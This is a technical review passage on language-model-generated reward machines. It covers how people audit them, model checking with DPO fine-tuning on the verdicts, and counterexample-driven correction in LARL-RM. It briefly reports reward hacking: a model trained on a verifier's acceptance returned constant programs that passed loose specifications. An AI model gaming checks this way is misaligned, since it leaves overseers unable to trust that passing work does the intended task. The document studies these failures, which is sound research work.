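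| What happens if the agent drops the key? | look at the arrows out of u1 | find the branch that applies at that stage |
| Does each episode start afresh? | check the initial state and that the program resets to it | find the code outside this function that resets mem |
| Do the tests detect the right things? | read the labelling functions | read the same functions |

If the line `mem.had_key = True` were missing, the agent would receive 0.2 at every step while it held the key and no reward for opening the door. A reviewer could easily overlook one missing assignment among 16 lines. The equivalent mistake in the machine is an arrow from u0 back to itself, labelled has_key with a reward of 0.2, which is much easier to spot.

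One advantage of the code is that the order of its branches determines what happens if the door is open and the agent has lost the key at the same step. The printed machine has no rule for this case.

Most generated reward code doesn't divide the task so neatly. As the 2026 review explains, rewards for complex tasks are commonly weighted sums,

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K,

where the terms might measure distance, stability, energy use and collisions. Such a reward can guide a robot at every step, which the simple machines in ARM-FM can't do. But there may be no short list of stages to recover from it. To find out whether the robot could earn more by hovering near an object than by finishing the task, a reviewer would have to consider the weights, the length of the episode and how the robot can move.

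A prompt for reward code could require the language model to store the current stage in one variable and write one branch per stage. The result would be a reward machine written in Python, almost as easy to check as the original. The advantage therefore comes from restricting what the model can write, and an automaton is one convenient way to do that. The review similarly recommends that language models propose the meaning of a reward in a restricted language, while trusted software connects it to the environment and calculates the reward values.

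### Labelling functions are code too

One objection is that a reward machine only moves the difficult code into event detection. The machine for UnlockToUnlock has eight arrows, but detecting its events takes more than 50 lines of Python. The strip of columns in UnlockToUnlock and the fixed colours in KeyCorridor are both problems with event detection. Someone who reads only the diagram will see an arrow labelled "entered goal room" and have no reason to doubt it. If a neural network detects the events from camera images, there is no detection code to read, and the reviewer has to measure the network's error rates instead.

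This objection is largely right, but the remaining code is easier to check. A labelling function in ARM-FM checks whether one condition currently holds. It stores nothing and sets no reward, so a person can test it on its own. For has_key, a reviewer could give the agent a key and check that the function returns True, then swap the key for a ball and check that it returns False. For entered_goal_room, the reviewer could place the agent in each room in turn, preferably in more than one layout. Well-organised reward code allows the same tests, but a model that writes free-form code may mix detection, memory and reward values in a single expression.

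The machine can also limit the damage from a wrong function. If all four DoorKey functions returned True and False at random, the machine could still give at most 1.5 in an episode, before discounting, because the rewards around its only loop add up to zero and it can take each of the last two arrows only once. In a weighted sum, a wrong distance function can add a wrong amount at every step. This protection depends on the rewards as well as the format, and the Meta-World machine lacks it because the rewards around one of its loops add up to more than zero.

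A limit on the total reward doesn't make the reward correct. If at_goal returned True in the wrong place, the agent would learn to go there and would still collect the full 1.5. In the terms of the 2026 review, this kind of limit is structural assurance, which restricts the effects of a bad reward without proving that the reward means the right thing. The review lists four other kinds of evidence:

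- Format validity: a program can parse the reward.
- Execution validity: the reward runs without numerical or other errors.
- Semantic validity: the reward increases with real progress on the task.
- Behavioural validity: a policy that maximises the reward does what people wanted.

The first two checks in the review procedure cover format, and the other three cover semantics. None of them tests the agent's behaviour, which requires training a policy and watching what it does.

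A reviewer also can't find an omission like the dropped key in UnlockPickup by reading the functions, but can find it with the fourth check, because that check starts from what can happen in the environment.

### How well people read specifications

Several user studies have tested how well people understand specifications similar to reward machines, and the results don't support much confidence in a quick reading. In the most relevant one, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to check rules for a simulated game of capture the flag. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that can include numbers and time limits. Each person judged 30 combinations of a starting position and a set of rules, with three possible answers:

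- every plan that follows the rules wins
- some plans that follow the rules lose
- no plan can follow the rules

On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always gave the same answer would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards calling specifications valid, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. This is a serious bias in a reviewer, whose main job is to notice errors.

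People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Each specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format did not significantly affect accuracy. Clear event names and English descriptions may therefore make a reward machine more pleasant to read without making its errors easier to find.

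Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the people who wrote the paper. *Little Tricky Logic* studied students and researchers and found that both made similar mistakes with linear temporal logic. Errors came most often from translating English into formulas, so asking people to write specifications themselves wouldn't avoid the problem.

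*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working through examples helps people check a specification. Its 55 participants reviewed specifications for a simpler game, in which an agent has to reach a target without getting too close to its opponents. Two of the three groups had to draw routes that followed the specification's rules. They needed three winning routes before they could call a specification valid, or one losing route before they could call it invalid. In one of these groups, a program also checked whether each route followed the rules.

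| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% |
| Routes required, no feedback | 66% |
| Routes required, with feedback | 67% |

Guessing would give 50%, since there were two possible answers. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit from drawing routes, but drawing them didn't solve the problem. Three winning routes are also weak evidence about whether a losing one exists.

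The results were much better in *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), which tested people without AI expertise on simple tasks for robots and a self-driving car. Fifteen participants saw either a list of goals or a table of rewards and chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. A table might, for example, give 50 points for ending the task while holding a suitcase. Participants were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards.

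The participants had an easier question than a reviewer does, because they only had to recognise the right behaviour among three videos, while a reviewer has to consider behaviour that nobody has shown them. The tasks had six or seven facts and four or five actions, and the agent couldn't get stuck in a loop. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for more complex tasks and leave a comparison with reward machines to future work.

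A second group of 15 people had to write the specifications themselves and did far worse. Only 47% of their reward tables and 18% of their goal lists were correct. Many people listed intermediate facts as goals, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later puts down. After Rani and colleagues changed the videos to highlight facts that became false, five new participants got 67% of reward tables and 73% of goal lists right. These results suggest that it is sensible to have a language model write the reward and a person check it, at least for simple tasks.

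None of these studies compares generated reward machines with generated reward code, and no other published study appears to do so. The claim that machines are easier to audit rests on their structure and on examples like those above. Temporal logic formulas are also an imperfect substitute for reward machines, because a reviewer can check an automaton one arrow at a time, while the participants in both signal temporal logic studies had to judge everything the rules allowed at once.

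A direct test would give reviewers the same tasks as reward machines, with their labelling functions, and as reward code. Some versions would be correct, and others would contain known faults, such as a missing penalty, an early ending or a function that detects the wrong door. The experimenters would measure how many faults reviewers found, how often they objected to correct versions and how long they took. A third group could receive the machine with the five checks as a form to fill in. If that group did much better than reviewers who only had to answer "correct" or "incorrect", the bias towards approval would be partly due to the way the question is asked.

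## Model checking a generated automaton and fine-tuning the language model on the verdicts

A model checker searches every possible run of an automaton for one that breaks a given rule. It can therefore find faults that appear only when events happen in an unusual order, which a person checking the automaton one transition at a time might miss. Since 2022, researchers have run model checkers on automata written by language models, at first to find errors and later to produce training data for the models. Most of these automata are controllers, which choose the agent's actions, so using the method on reward machines extends it to a different kind of automaton.

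### Checking a right turn by hand

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, asked Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, how to turn right at a traffic light. GLM2FSA's rules turned the answer into a controller with one state per step:

- q1: observe the traffic light.
- q2: if it is green, go straight.
- q3: look for a car from the left.
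- q4: if no car is coming from the left, check for a pedestrian on the right.
- q5: if there is no pedestrian on the right, turn right.

Besides the controller, a model checker needs a model of the environment, which lists the possible situations, the events that hold in each, and which situations can follow which. It also needs a rule in temporal logic. The rule here forbids turning right into a car or a pedestrian:

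G((car from left ∨ pedestrian at right) → ¬turn right)

The checker combines the environment model and the controller into a product, whose states are pairs (p, q) of a situation p and a controller state q. The product can move from (p, q) to (p′, q′) if the environment can go from p to p′ and the controller has an arrow from q to q′ whose condition holds in p. Each step is labeled with the events in p and the controller's action. If the labels along any path through the product break the rule, the checker prints one such path as a counterexample. Otherwise, the controller passes.

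We can do this by hand for q4 and q5. With only two events, there are four situations: clear, car, pedestrian, and both. We assume any situation can follow any other.

| Situation | In q4 | In q5 |
|---|---|---|
| clear | check for pedestrians, go to q5 | turn right |
| car | wait | turn right, which breaks the rule |
| pedestrian | check for pedestrians, go to q5 | wait |
| both | wait | wait |

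The pair (car, q5) breaks the rule, and the product can reach it from (clear, q4). This gives a two-step counterexample in which the road is clear when the controller checks for cars, and a car arrives while the controller is checking for pedestrians. In the counterexample that Yang and colleagues report for the full controller, the light also turns red at that moment.

After fine-tuning, Llama's answer had the car check for both dangers before turning, which puts both conditions on one transition. The car then turns only when neither danger is present, so the controller passes model checking.

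The full driving vocabulary has ten events, which give up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 situations. With five steps and a final state, the product would have up to 6,144 pairs. That is too many to check by hand, but NuSMV, the model checker Yang and colleagues used, can check them easily. To keep the product small, they wrote a separate environment model for each type of intersection and left out impossible situations.

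### Using counterexamples to rewrite the query

Yang and colleagues had already built a repair loop around GLM2FSA in 2022. When a controller failed, a person read the counterexample and asked GPT-3 to revise its steps. In their main example, a pedestrian crosses the road at a traffic light, and the rule is

(traffic light ∧ G F(green ∧ ¬car coming)) → F goal.

"G F" means "again and again", so the rule requires the pedestrian to reach the other side as long as there are repeated chances to cross safely. The controller passed on the third attempt:

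| Attempt | Counterexample | The person's request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the pedestrian stays in the starting situation forever | add the action "approach pedestrian crossing" |
| 2 | the light turns red while the pedestrian waits for cars, and the pedestrian crosses anyway | cross only when the light is green and no cars are coming |
| 3 | none | none |

The first failure occurred because the environment model required an explicit action for approaching the crossing and GPT-3 hadn't included one, so it wasn't really a mistake about traffic. The second was a dangerous error that a person could easily have overlooked in four sensible-looking steps.

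Differences in wording can also cause false failures. In another example, Yang and colleagues checked GPT-3's instructions for rebooting a modem and router against an internet provider's instructions. They first asked GPT-3 whether pairs of phrases such as "unplug the modem's power cord" and "unplug the modem" had the same effect, and merged those that did. The check then revealed two missing waiting periods. If GPT-3 had wrongly matched two phrases, the checker would have verified a different procedure from the one GPT-3 wrote.

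GLM2FSA also has an automatic repair method that doesn't use the content of the counterexample. It prompts GPT-3 to split the steps into substeps until the controller passes verification or the splitting reaches a maximum depth, then removes any substeps the controller can pass without. For a road without a traffic light, this method added substeps for looking left and right, which the environment model required.

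Later evidence suggests that the counterexample itself helps. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), language models answered questions about what a machine must do in a given state, and a solver checked the answers. Returning the violated requirements with a concrete counterexample improved results by 18.5 percentage points over returning the requirements alone.

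### From verdicts to training pairs

The repair loop fixes one answer at a time and usually needs a person. The 2023 paper instead uses the checker's verdicts to change the language model. Yang and colleagues call this method direct preference optimization via automated feedback, or DPO-AF:

1. Ask the language model for the steps of a driving task several times, so that it gives different answers.
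2. Have it rewrite each answer using a fixed list of events and actions.
3. Build a controller from each answer and combine it with the environment model.
4. Count how many of 15 traffic rules each controller satisfies.
5. For every two answers to the same task, prefer the one with the higher count.
6. Fine-tune the language model on these preferences.

With m answers per task, there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Eight answers give 28 pairs per task, or 280 across ten tasks. Two answers with the same count don't produce a preference, so there can be fewer preferences than pairs.

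Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a standard method for training on such pairs. Let x be the task, y₁ the preferred answer and y₂ the other one. P is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability under the original model. DPO increases the margin

[log P(y₁ | x) − log P₀(y₁ | x)] − [log P(y₂ | x) − log P₀(y₂ | x)].

Fine-tuning makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other than it was under the original model. The model checker supplies the preferences, which usually come from people, so producing more pairs requires only computing time. The margin between the two answers has no effect. An answer that satisfies 15 rules is preferred to one that satisfies 14 just as it is to one that satisfies 3.

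Mistakes in step 2 can also make a controller break rules. The training therefore favours answers that are easy to translate into the listed events, as well as answers that describe safe driving.

### Results with Llama 2 7B

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 3,000 pairs. They saved a copy of the model every 20 passes through the data and checked the controllers that each copy produced. On average, the share of the 15 rules that the controllers satisfied rose from about 60% to over 90%, both for tasks in the training data and for other driving tasks.

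Training and testing used the same 15 rules, so the results show that the improvement carries over to new driving tasks, but not that the model learned to follow rules it hadn't trained on. Yang and colleagues expected some overfitting to the driving domain and consider it acceptable for a specialised model.

They also used Carla, a driving simulator, to run controllers generated before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the events and actions in each run and checked them against five rules. The share of runs that satisfied each rule was higher after fine-tuning. Simulator runs can replace the formal check when no environment model is available, although they can miss a rare sequence that a model checker would find.

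To argue that the controllers would also work on real roads, Yang and colleagues compared an object detector's accuracy on images from Carla and from real driving. The accuracy was similar at each confidence level. This suggests that average results in the simulator may carry over, but it doesn't support their stronger claim that the formal guarantee does too. The proof assumes that the controller receives correct events, and a detector that is equally unreliable in both settings doesn't satisfy that assumption.

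### What the count rewards

A car that never moves satisfies 12 of the 15 rules, or 80%, because it can't run a red light or hit anyone while turning. The three rules it breaks require the car to move eventually after a green light or at an empty stop sign. Controllers from the original Llama model satisfied less than 80% of the rules on average. After fine-tuning, the figure rose above 90%, so the model didn't just learn to write controllers that keep the car still. But none of the 15 rules requires the car to complete the turn it was asked to make.

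Counting also gives every rule the same weight. A controller that turns right without checking for pedestrians may break only the rule about turning right, while one that stays at the traffic light forever breaks two rules about moving after a green light. DPO-AF would then train the model to prefer the first controller, even though it can hit a pedestrian. The count also doesn't reflect how often a violation happens, since one bad run out of thousands is enough to break a rule.

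Fine-tuning changed Llama's answer for turning left at a light with a green arrow in a way that shows how much depends on the rules:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| When the arrow is not green | wait | stop |
| When the arrow turns green | wait for oncoming traffic to clear, then turn | turn |
| Rules satisfied | all except one | all 15 |

The original controller failed because the arrow can change while the car waits for oncoming traffic, and the car may then turn in front of a car from the side. The new controller turns only on green, but it no longer checks for other cars. Another of the 15 rules forbids turning left while a car is coming from the left. The new controller can pass that rule only if the environment model excludes such a car while the arrow is green, so passing doesn't show that the controller is safe when other drivers run red lights. GLM2FSA's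 road-crossing check relied on a similar assumption that no car comes when the pedestrian light is green.

People can also make mistakes in the checker's inputs. The 2023 paper describes a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow, but lists its transitions in the opposite direction. In the printed code for GLM2FSA's road-crossing example, a pedestrian waiting at a red light moves to the state for roads without lights, where they can cross as soon as no car is coming. This is probably a misprint, but the check wouldn't catch it because the rule in that code requires only that the pedestrian get across.

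Whether the controller for the improved right turn passes also depends on timing. The printed code tests its conditions at one step and turns at the next, but pedestrians can appear at any step. A pedestrian may therefore appear just as the car turns, so the code breaks the rule it should satisfy. Under the paper's definition of the product, the test and the turn happen in the same step, so the controller passes.

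### Later versions, 2024 to 2026

The same research group soon tried a simpler way to choose training data in *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024). They had GPT-4o-mini write robot programs and converted these into automata. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 programs that satisfied every rule, so they didn't have to weigh one violation against another. Fine-tuning raised the probability of satisfying the three driving rules to nearly 100%, but putting one worked example in the prompt, without fine-tuning, did about as well. On other robots and tasks, fine-tuning raised the probability by an average of 30%.

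In one counterexample, a robot has to fetch a backpack and may ask for help only when both a person and the backpack are in the room. One generated program let the robot ask a person for help, be told "no", and ask the next person without checking that the backpack was still there, even though the first person might have taken it. Ordinary testing could easily miss this case. However, an empty program, which does nothing, satisfies all three driving rules and the rule about asking for help.

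In *LAD-VF*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) used the share of broken rules to rewrite the prompt instead of changing the model. One language model wrote the plan, and another suggested changes to the prompt after each check. These are the average shares of 15 driving rules that GPT-4o's plans satisfied on test tasks:

| Method | Share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Rules included in the prompt | 0.013 |
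| Worked examples in the prompt | 0.800 |
| Prompt rewritten using the checker's feedback | 0.860 |
| Rewritten prompt and worked examples | 0.950 |
| Fine-tuning on the checker's rankings | 0.978 |

Fine-tuning scored highest, but its lead over the rewritten prompt with examples is smaller than the variation between runs. The score of 0.013 is so low that it probably reflects plans the checker couldn't process, since even a stationary car would satisfy most driving rules. A rewritten prompt also has the advantage of being readable, unlike changes to a model's weights.

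Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, tried to reduce the expert work of writing rules in temporal logic. A language model judges whether a plan follows a rule in plain English and explains its verdict. A small neural network then predicts whether a model checker would agree. They trained the network on 400 plans labelled by a model checker, and the combined system predicted compliance with over 90% accuracy in four robot domains. Using its predictions to select or rank training data improved compliance by 10% to 20% over other fine-tuning methods. The method avoids the need to write a formula for each new rule, but it gives an estimated probability instead of a proof. It is also slower on each plan, since a prediction takes about 2.5 seconds and a formal check takes less than 0.1.

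Other groups have addressed the problem of weighting all violations equally. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on plans validated by a formal tool, then used reinforcement learning with graded rewards. According to *EvoPlan* (2026), the grades distinguish a badly formatted plan, an impossible action, a safety violation, an unmet goal and success. A plan succeeds only if it is safe and reaches the goal, so doing nothing isn't enough. Fan and colleagues call their grading scheme a reward machine, but it scores a language model's plan rather than an agent's progress through an environment.

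*SLoSa* (2026) explicitly separates the grades. A successful plan scores 1, a badly formatted one scores −1, and each other type of failure has its own range of negative scores, with the ranges ordered by severity. Progress towards the goal affects the score only within that range, so a plan can't make up for a safety violation by getting closer to the goal.

Fine-tuning on a model checker's verdicts doesn't help if the rules being checked are too weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a language model that received a reward whenever a verifier accepted its program. Some specifications were so loose that a program returning a constant satisfied them, so the model got the full reward without writing the intended algorithm. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write the specifications themselves and gives no reward for trivially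 true ones, because a meaningless specification that passes could otherwise score higher than a meaningful attempt that fails.

A language model can also write the checker's inputs. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 translated planning problems into NuSMV models and temporal logic properties. This removes much of the manual work, but an error in interpreting a task may appear in both the NuSMV model and the property, and the check will then pass.

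### Rules to check on a reward machine

A reward machine doesn't choose actions, so its environment model has to let the agent do anything that is physically possible. The product then covers an untrained agent's mistakes as well as successful runs, and it excludes impossible traces. As *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out, two machines can both be correct and still differ on traces that the environment never produces. Without an environment model, a check of the DoorKey machine would report that it has no rule for losing the key and opening the door in the same step, which can't happen.

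Parac and colleagues include an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for unrecoverable failure in their definition of a reward machine, which makes rules about endings easy to write. Let "finishes" be true at the step when the machine enters its accepting state, and let "u1" be true if the machine is in u1 after the step. These rules would catch several of the faults described earlier:

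| What to check | Example | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The machine finishes only when the task is complete | G(finishes → at goal) | KeyCorridor's machine ends when the door opens |
| Completing the task always finishes the machine | G(at goal → finishes) | the machine requires a milestone that a good solution can skip |
| Recorded progress is still true | G(u1 → has key) | there is no arrow for dropping the key |
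| A forbidden event prevents success | G(decoration → G ¬finishes) | one state lacks the arrow to failure |
| The machine can finish | G ¬finishes should fail | no path leads to the accepting state |

The last check catches machines that never finish, which would pass some of the other checks. In this check, a counterexample is a good result because it is a successful run that a person can inspect.

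The environment model should record facts such as the agent's position separately from the labelling function's output. In a mirror-image level, the UnlockToUnlock machine's labelling function detects the wrong room, but the machine would still pass a rule that used only that function's output. The check can find the error if the rule refers to the actual room.

The rules in the table don't cover the sizes of the rewards. But if the machine's diagram contains a loop whose rewards add up to a positive number, the product can show whether the agent can repeat that loop in the environment.

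Fine-tuning a language model on these verdicts would also require ranking the faults. A machine that finishes before the task is complete should probably rank as worse than one that omits an intermediate reward, because it can train the agent to do the wrong thing. Where an expert's machine exists, a program could instead reward the language model for writing an equivalent one. *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation with an Open Property-Equivalence Verifier for NL-to-SVA Generation* (2026) uses this kind of equivalence check to train models that write formal properties for computer hardware. Checking equivalence suits reward machines because two correct machines can have different state names and layouts.

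## Correcting the machine from the agent's experience

A model checker can only test an automaton against rules that somebody has written down. The agent's training episodes provide a test that doesn't need written rules, because each episode records which events occurred and what reward the environment gave. If the environment rewards an episode that the generated automaton rejects, the automaton is wrong. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues built LARL-RM around counterexamples of this kind.

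### LARL-RM's loop

In LARL-RM, the language model writes a task automaton D, and a conventional program infers the reward machine A on which the agent trains. The loop runs as follows:

1. The language model writes D, and the program chooses an initial reward machine A that is compatible with it.
2. The agent runs an episode and updates its value estimates, with a separate set for each state of A.
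3. The program compares the rewards the agent received with those A gives for the same events. If they differ, it stores the trace and its rewards in a set X.
4. If X contains a rewarded trace that D rejects, the program adds the trace to the prompt and asks the language model for a new D. Each request counts against a fixed query budget.
5. If X or D has changed, a satisfiability solver finds the smallest reward machine that reproduces every reward in X and is compatible with D. The agent's value estimates start again from scratch.

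A satisfiability solver searches for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Here it looks for a suitable machine with one state, then with two, and so on until it succeeds.

In the coffee task, D narrows the search. Suppose the agent has had one rewarded run, in which it fetched coffee and then reached the office. The smallest machine that reproduces this run has one state and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent is at the office. Without D, the solver would try two states only after the agent had visited the office with no coffee and received no reward. If D requires coffee first, the solver rules out the one-state machine immediately, without that counterexample or a restart, because the machine would reward a trace that D rejects.

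But D can only rule out rewards. A one-state machine that always gives 0 is compatible with any D, and until the agent earns its first reward, it is also the smallest machine that fits. Compatibility alone therefore doesn't help an agent find a sparse reward for the first time. The DoorKey machine, by contrast, gives 0.2 as soon as the agent has the key.

### What compatibility leaves out

Compatibility requires D to accept every trace that ends with a positive reward, but places no condition on other traces. An automaton that accepts every trace is therefore compatible but useless, because it never rules out any reward machine. It also never produces a counterexample, so the program never requests a better automaton.

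The prompt updates can thus correct an automaton that is too strict but not one that is too permissive. For example, the KeyCorridor machine that Creus Castanyer and colleagues present finishes when the door opens instead of when the agent reaches the goal, yet it would pass the test. Used as a task automaton, it would accept every trace in which the agent opens the door and continues to the goal, so no rewarded trace would contradict it.

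The agent could still learn the right behaviour. If A rewarded opening the door and the environment didn't, the program would store that trace and the solver would correct A. But the language model would never receive the trace. A version of the loop that also returned unrewarded traces accepted by D could correct this kind of mistake.

### The unnecessary intersection

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues tested the loop with GPT-3.5-Turbo on two versions of their driving task. In one, the car has to go to intersection J and then intersection b. In the other, it can take any route to b, as long as the light there is green and no car or pedestrian is in the way.

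In the version where the car could choose its route, GPT-3.5's first automaton wrongly required J before b ∧ g ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬p. The car then reached b by another route, producing a trace that the environment rewarded but the automaton rejected. With this one counterexample in the prompt, GPT-3.5 returned an automaton without J.

The paper also describes the true machine as equivalent to an automaton that prescribes a route. But under the paper's own definition, such an automaton is incompatible with the true machine if the car can earn the reward by another route.

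This correction depends on exploration. A car that has learned to drive through J completes the task every time, so its success rate doesn't reveal a problem, even if the route is a detour. The car produces the counterexample only when it tries another route.

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues also ran the system without prompt updates, keeping the first automaton throughout. They averaged five runs for each version:

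- With a compatible automaton, the agent learned faster than with no automaton. Prompt updates make no difference here, because there are no counterexamples.
- With an incompatible automaton and no updates, learning could be slower than with no automaton.
- With an incompatible automaton and updates, the agent again learned faster than with no automaton.

All versions eventually reached the optimal policy. The tests show that the loop can recover from an unnecessary requirement in a very small automaton, but they don't show how well it handles several errors at once.

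### Treating the language model as an adversary

Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues also prove that the language model can't prevent the agent from eventually learning the task. They assume nothing about the quality of its automata, so the proof covers a model that tries to mislead the agent. If episodes are long enough, LARL-RM almost surely learns a machine that agrees with the true one on every trace the environment can produce, and it converges to an optimal policy. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 as the number of episodes grows without limit. The required episode length is

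m = max{2|M| · (|A| + 1) · n_max, |M| · (|A| + 1)²},

where |M| is the number of environment states, |A| is the number of states in the true reward machine, and n_max is the size of the largest automaton the language model writes. With 25 environment states, a 4-state machine and a 5-state automaton, the two terms are 2 × 25 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 and 25 × 5² = 625. Episodes therefore need at least 1,250 steps.

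The figure of 1,250 comes from counting what a program would have to track to recognise a trace that refutes D:

- the environment state (25 possibilities)
- the state of the true machine, plus one extra state for rewards that the machine would not give (5)
- whether the latest reward was positive (2)
- the state of D (5)

A refuting trace with more than 1,250 steps must pass through the same combination twice. Cutting out the steps in between leaves a shorter trace that still refutes D, so at least one refuting trace fits within the limit. The same argument, applied to traces that distinguish two reward machines, gives the 625. The query budget limits the number of bad automata, so the agent eventually refutes all of them.

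A needlessly large automaton would require longer episodes, with a minimum of 12,500 steps if the language model wrote one with 50 states. The theorem also puts no limit on the number of episodes. An agent that chooses randomly among five actions has about a 1 in 95 trillion chance of producing a particular sequence of 20 moves, so finding a rare counterexample could take far too long.

The proof for LARL-RM relies on the algorithm discarding any automaton that a rewarded trace has refuted, but the printed version omits this step once the query budget has run out. It would then keep calling the solver to find a machine that fits both X and the refuted automaton, and no such machine exists. Anyone reimplementing LARL-RM has to add the step.

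The solver also requires the machine to match every stored reward exactly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that when rewards are noisy, two runs with the same events may earn different rewards, and no ordinary reward machine can reproduce both. Even without such a conflict, the inferred machine tends to become impractically large because it fits the noise. The paper's baseline remedy is to repeat each stored trace several times and average the rewards, but this only works if the agent can reproduce a trace on demand.

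### When the generated machine is the only reward

LARL-RM can correct its automata because the environment supplies a true reward. If a generated machine supplies all the rewards, they always match the machine's output, so there can be no counterexample.

For example, if the reward machine forbids decorations only until the agent has the coffee, the agent can walk over them on the way to the office and still collect the full reward, so nothing in its experience contradicts the machine.

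Experience can reveal a task that the agent can't complete. If the machine requires a red key and the level has none, the agent will never reach the final state, and someone can investigate. The cause may be unclear, because the results look the same if the task is difficult but possible, or if a labelling function never returns True. But however long the agent trains, its experience can't reveal that the machine specifies the wrong task.

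Generated reward code has the same limitation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a system that looks for warning signs during training and passes them to the language model, which revises the code. One sign is high reward with low success. This can happen if the code gives 0.02 for every forward move, so the agent earns more by walking around than by finishing. To detect this, the system needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the generated code.

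Creus Castanyer and colleagues had such a measure in the environment's reward for finishing. They added it to the machine's rewards, but a program could also have compared the two and flagged episodes in which the machine finished but the environment gave no reward. Without any environment reward, the missing information has to come from another source, such as expert demonstrations or a person who judges episodes. Demonstrations supplied it when Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues left a rule out of the task description.

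### How well language models use counterexamples

LARL-RM's driving tests give little evidence of how well a language model can use counterexamples when the automaton is more complicated. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) studied this with regular expressions, which a program can convert into automata. The model receives no description of the task, only strings labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and has to write an expression that separates them. A teacher program compares its answer with the correct expression and returns strings that the two classify differently.

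The program groups similar counterexamples. For example, it can return S[0-9]#run, where [0-9] stands for any digit, instead of listing S2#run and S8#run separately. In the full agent version, the model also explains why its previous attempt failed. It then revises its answer until the expression is valid and fits every counterexample so far, or until it runs out of retries.

These are the success rates for simple expressions, with 63 runs behind each figure. The levels count how deeply repetitions are nested inside one another:

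| Levels of nested repetition | Random examples | Grouped counterexamples | Grouped counterexamples, full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |

At two levels, grouping counterexamples instead of using them individually raised the full agent's success rate from 47.6% to 85.7%. Success also depended on the model. At four levels, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 85.7%, compared with 38.1% for the open-weight model GPT-oss-120B.

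Grouping counterexamples should suit reward machines, because many labels differ only in events that don't matter. With eight events, "office" is true in 128 labels, and one grouped counterexample could cover them all. But Liu and colleagues' program can form groups because it has the correct expression. An agent's episode provides only one trace, so the agent would need more episodes to find out which events in it matter. The program also returns strings that the model's expression wrongly accepts, which LARL-RM doesn't do.

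*Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning* (2026) proves that a counterexample is much more useful than a bare "no". Suppose the correct automaton accepts only one string of 20 letters, each a or b. It needs only 22 states, but there are about a million possible strings, and each "no" may rule out only one. If the teacher has to provide a counterexample, the learner can propose an automaton that accepts nothing, and the counterexample will be the correct string.

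Even good counterexamples don't guarantee that a language model will reach the right answer. *Designing FSMs Specifications from Requirements with GPT 4.0* (2026) has GPT-4 repair state machines using counterexamples, and warns that the model could keep producing wrong machines forever. LARL-RM prevents such an endless loop by limiting the number of queries.

### Learning a machine from traces alone

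LARL-RM's solver can also work without a language model, as earlier methods do. L* needs an oracle to answer its queries, and *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that one may not be available in practice. Many newer methods therefore use the agent's own traces and infer a new machine whenever a trace contradicts the current one. Others work from a fixed set of recordings. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites a 2019 result that the smallest machine isn't always the best when the agent can't observe the whole environment. This is a reason for caution about LARL-RM, which favors small machines.

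A machine can also fit the recorded traces and fail on new ones. *Trace2ST* (2026) compares an automata learner with a language model at reconstructing industrial control programs from recordings. The automata learner scored 0.97 on the training recording but 0.40 on new ones, where the language model scored 0.94. The gap was mainly due to timers, since a three-second timer takes 30 automaton states if the controller checks its inputs every 0.1 seconds, while the language model can write a single timer instruction. A language model that had to write a reward machine would lose this advantage.

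Traces may also fail to show that an event matters. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office that the agent can reach only by passing the coffee machine. Every successful trace then contains coffee, so the smallest reward machine that fits the traces needs only the event "office". A language model that reads "fetch coffee and take it to the office" would probably include both events.

When sensors are unreliable, a contradiction may just be a detection error, so Parac and colleagues' system, Prob-IRM, doesn't relearn the machine after every one. At the end of each episode, it calculates an error of −log p, where p is the probability that its belief assigned to the actual outcome (success, failure or neither). If the agent succeeded but the belief assigned success a probability of 10%, the error is 2.3. The system considers a new machine when the average error exceeds 0.6, which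 corresponds to a probability of about 55%, and adopts it only if it scores better than the current one on the stored examples.

Each example also has a penalty for ignoring it, so the solver can leave out rare traces that are probably errors. On most tasks, agents with these learned machines eventually performed about as well as agents with handcrafted ones. An earlier method that had to fit every trace did much worse with noisy sensors. The solver can be slow, though. When the agent had to visit four locations in order with 80% sensor confidence, the solver took an average of 27% of the total training time, and 75% in the worst run.

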